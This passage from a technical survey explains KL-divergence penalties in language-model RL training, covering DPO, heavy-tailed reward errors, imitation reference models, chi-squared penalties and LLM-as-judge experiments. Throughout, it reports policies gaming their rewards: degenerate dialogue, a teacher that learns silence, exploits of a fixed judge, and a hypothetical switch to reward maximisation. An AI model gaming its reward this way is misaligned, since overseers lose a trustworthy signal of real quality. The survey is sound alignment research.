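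Ninety crowdworkers talked to the trained bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Bots trained with the KL penalty scored 14.0 to 14.7 in total, and those without it scored about 11. One unpenalised bot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and its phrases often made little sense. The penalised bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

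The penalty clearly reduced the damage from maximising a crude reward, but the training may not have improved the conversations. The penalised bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pre-trained model did, but Jaques and colleagues found no improvement in the quality ratings. They suggest that their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

### Direct preference optimisation

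Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where σ is the logistic function. It then rearranges the closed-form optimum of the reverse-KL objective, derived earlier, to express the reward through the policy:

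$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\big],$$

where $h_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

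With λ = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other implies that people prefer the first only 53% of the time. To match people who prefer it 73% of the time, the policy has to increase the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by a factor of about 22,000.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO also matched or improved on PPO's responses in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

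DPO is an offline method if the comparisons are fixed, and its loss restrains the policy less than the KL objective it is derived from. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response 20%, the rejected one 20% and a third, unlogged response 60%. A policy that gives them 1%, 0.01% and 98.99% has a lower loss than one that gives them 39%, 1% and 60%, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. The preferred response has become twenty times rarer than under the reference, and most of the probability has gone to a response nobody has judged. When a pair has a single label, the loss also keeps falling as the ratio grows, whatever the value of λ.

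### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A policy can meet a strict limit on KL divergence and still earn a very high reward by exploiting rare errors in the learned reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the error. They assume that the error makes U heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

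For such a reward, they prove that some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The policy makes rewards above a threshold *t* occur with probability c/t. Each of those responses is worth more than *t*, so they add at least *c* to the average, while the KL cost shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. For example, suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above *t* is 1/t², which gives it an average reward of 2. With c = 10:

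| Threshold | Chance under reference | Chance under policy | Policy's average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |

If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.011 could raise its average by at most 0.15. If true quality has light tails, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so almost all the extra reward is error.

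A policy this close to the reference behaves almost exactly like it, so the main problem is that training achieves nothing useful, although the rare extreme responses could still do harm. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, and note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

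In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the rewards for tens of thousands of random or generated texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out exploits that require less divergence.

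The penalty can fail even when the reward's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens if quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but in practice the errors do not seem to be independent. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling responses. Selecting for ever higher reward then mostly selects middling responses with large positive errors, so quality stops rising. Its limit is 1, the top of the middling range, not 0 as they state. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward eventually lowered true quality.

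### A reference model that allows too much

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers would like the policy to stay close to trusted people, but can only keep it close to a reference model that imitates them. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. That error adds only 0.001 to the imitator's average loss on their data. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

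The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns prior weight to every computable way of behaving, with more for those that shorter programs can describe. One hypothesis is that a person will go on behaving as before, and another is that the person will do so until some unprecedented event and then maximise reward. Both fit the past equally well, so no data from before the event can distinguish them. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the instructions that describe the event, the reward and the switch.

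If those instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the ordinary hypothesis. A policy that makes the switch then incurs a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it maximises reward afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

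The argument is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the policy can find a way to reach it. Real models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so an experiment tested part of the reasoning with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. A policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. The policy network's design guaranteed that its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation never exceeded a budget.

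With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 per turn. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence but sustained it less well. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared conversations, it preferred the untrained model's to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

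Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. Total divergence is therefore a better guide than the average per token. The experiment does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to validate the theorem directly.

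As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as one of the models is correct, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and they hesitate to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

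### Poor coverage and the chi-squared penalty

The offline problem of missing data applies to human comparisons too. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well a reference model's data cover a policy by

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

A policy that always gives the same response, one with probability 0.001 under the reference model, has C = 1,000 but a KL divergence of only 6.9. The amount of data needed to evaluate the policy grows with C, so the KL divergence understates the uncertainty in the policy's reward. If the reward model's typical error is ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses can be about √C times as large.

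Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\right]=\tfrac12\,(C^\pi-1).$$

χPO changes DPO only slightly, replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm and clipping extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 11 times as probable as the reference does. With the KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about 22,000.

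They illustrate the difference with four responses. With their parameter *n* set to 100, the reference gives a safe response 50%, two rare responses 0.5% each and a bad response 49%. The safe response is worth 0.5, the first rare response 1 and the others 0. The data contain neither rare response, and the learned reward wrongly gives the value of 1 to the second. At λ = 0.1 the policies are:

| Penalty | Safe response | Overrated response | True average reward |
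|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A larger λ helps the KL policy, but its true reward never exceeds about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the overrated response also restores the bad one. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The possible shortfall depends on that policy's own coverage, not on the worst coverage in the policy class. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the penalised optimum. Choosing the best λ also requires information that the data do not contain.

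The chi-squared penalty would also block the heavy-tailed exploit in the earlier table. All three of those policies have a chi-squared divergence of about 50, so moving to a higher threshold no longer reduces the penalty, though it would with a still heavier tail. The penalty helps less when the imitator gives some probability to conduct the trusted people would never choose. That conduct incurs a larger penalty than before, but the penalty is still measured relative to the imitator.

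Long responses limit the guarantee further. If a policy doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, the ratio for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Many useful changes may therefore count as poorly covered.

### Fresh responses do not always bring fresh feedback

These coverage results apply to a fixed set of comparisons. Much language-model training instead generates new responses from the current policy and scores them, which can reveal errors that a fixed dataset would not.

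The source of the score determines whether training corrects those errors. A fixed reward model gives an overrated response the same inflated score every time, so training reinforces the error. People can correct it by labelling the new responses, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which updating the reward model with such labels reduced overoptimisation. A program that checks a mathematical answer against the known solution can also correct a false expectation, at least about the answer.

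*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the KL penalty with fresh responses and a fixed judge. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter language model that scored the responses of an 8-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger model served as the standard of true quality. The policies learned to exploit the judge, and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to reward hacking similar to that seen without a penalty. The paper notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found no measurable benefit from the penalty under their standard of true quality. These results count against using the penalty to compensate for a bad judge, though a weight above 0.1 might have had a different effect.

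### Why training still uses a KL term

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from a predictive model. In 2025, Shah and colleagues still called the penalty ubiquitous, but researchers now differ in whether they use it. The judge experiments, for example, used no penalty by default.

When a program checks the answers, the penalty matters less for guarding against a faulty reward and more for preserving variety. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by one valid method 30% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a very small positive λ, the optimal policy under the KL penalty almost always succeeds and uses the two methods in their original ratio, 75% to 25%. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a KL term makes the policy collapse onto the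 valid methods that were most probable at the start.

Training may not reach that optimum. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training models into the phase where overoptimisation appears, using the best policy so far as the reference. At ordinary penalty weights, the policy dropped some reasoning methods that generalised well, and performance fell. Reverse KL only lightly penalises dropping a method. If a reference uses four methods equally and the policy uses one of them 97% of the time, the reverse divergence is 1.22 and the forward divergence is 2.08. Raising λ to 1 made the penalty restrict useful changes as well as harmful ones.

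*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies the penalty so that the policy can produce correct answers more often while keeping their original proportions relative to one another. The paper reports a favourable trade-off between retaining earlier abilities and learning new tasks.

A small KL term can also slow a collapse that the reward causes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards based on a model's own confidence, which the model can raise without writing better code. A KL weight of 0.005 slowed the growth of confidence and the loss of variety for all four rewards tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, and moderately reduced the collapse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

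Some large training systems fall between offline and online learning, because they generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy while the current one trains. Shah and colleagues found that KL penalties can stabilise this asynchronous training, even though none of the penalty estimators they studied has an unbiased gradient when the responses come from an older policy.

Safety training also uses the penalty. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) rewards a model for good reasoning and responses on safety questions, and subtracts a KL penalty for moving far from an older policy. The information about what is safe has to come from the reward. If the older policy complies with a dangerous request, the penalty makes that behaviour harder to correct, much as the behaviour penalty in the driving example kept the car's speed above the safe limit.
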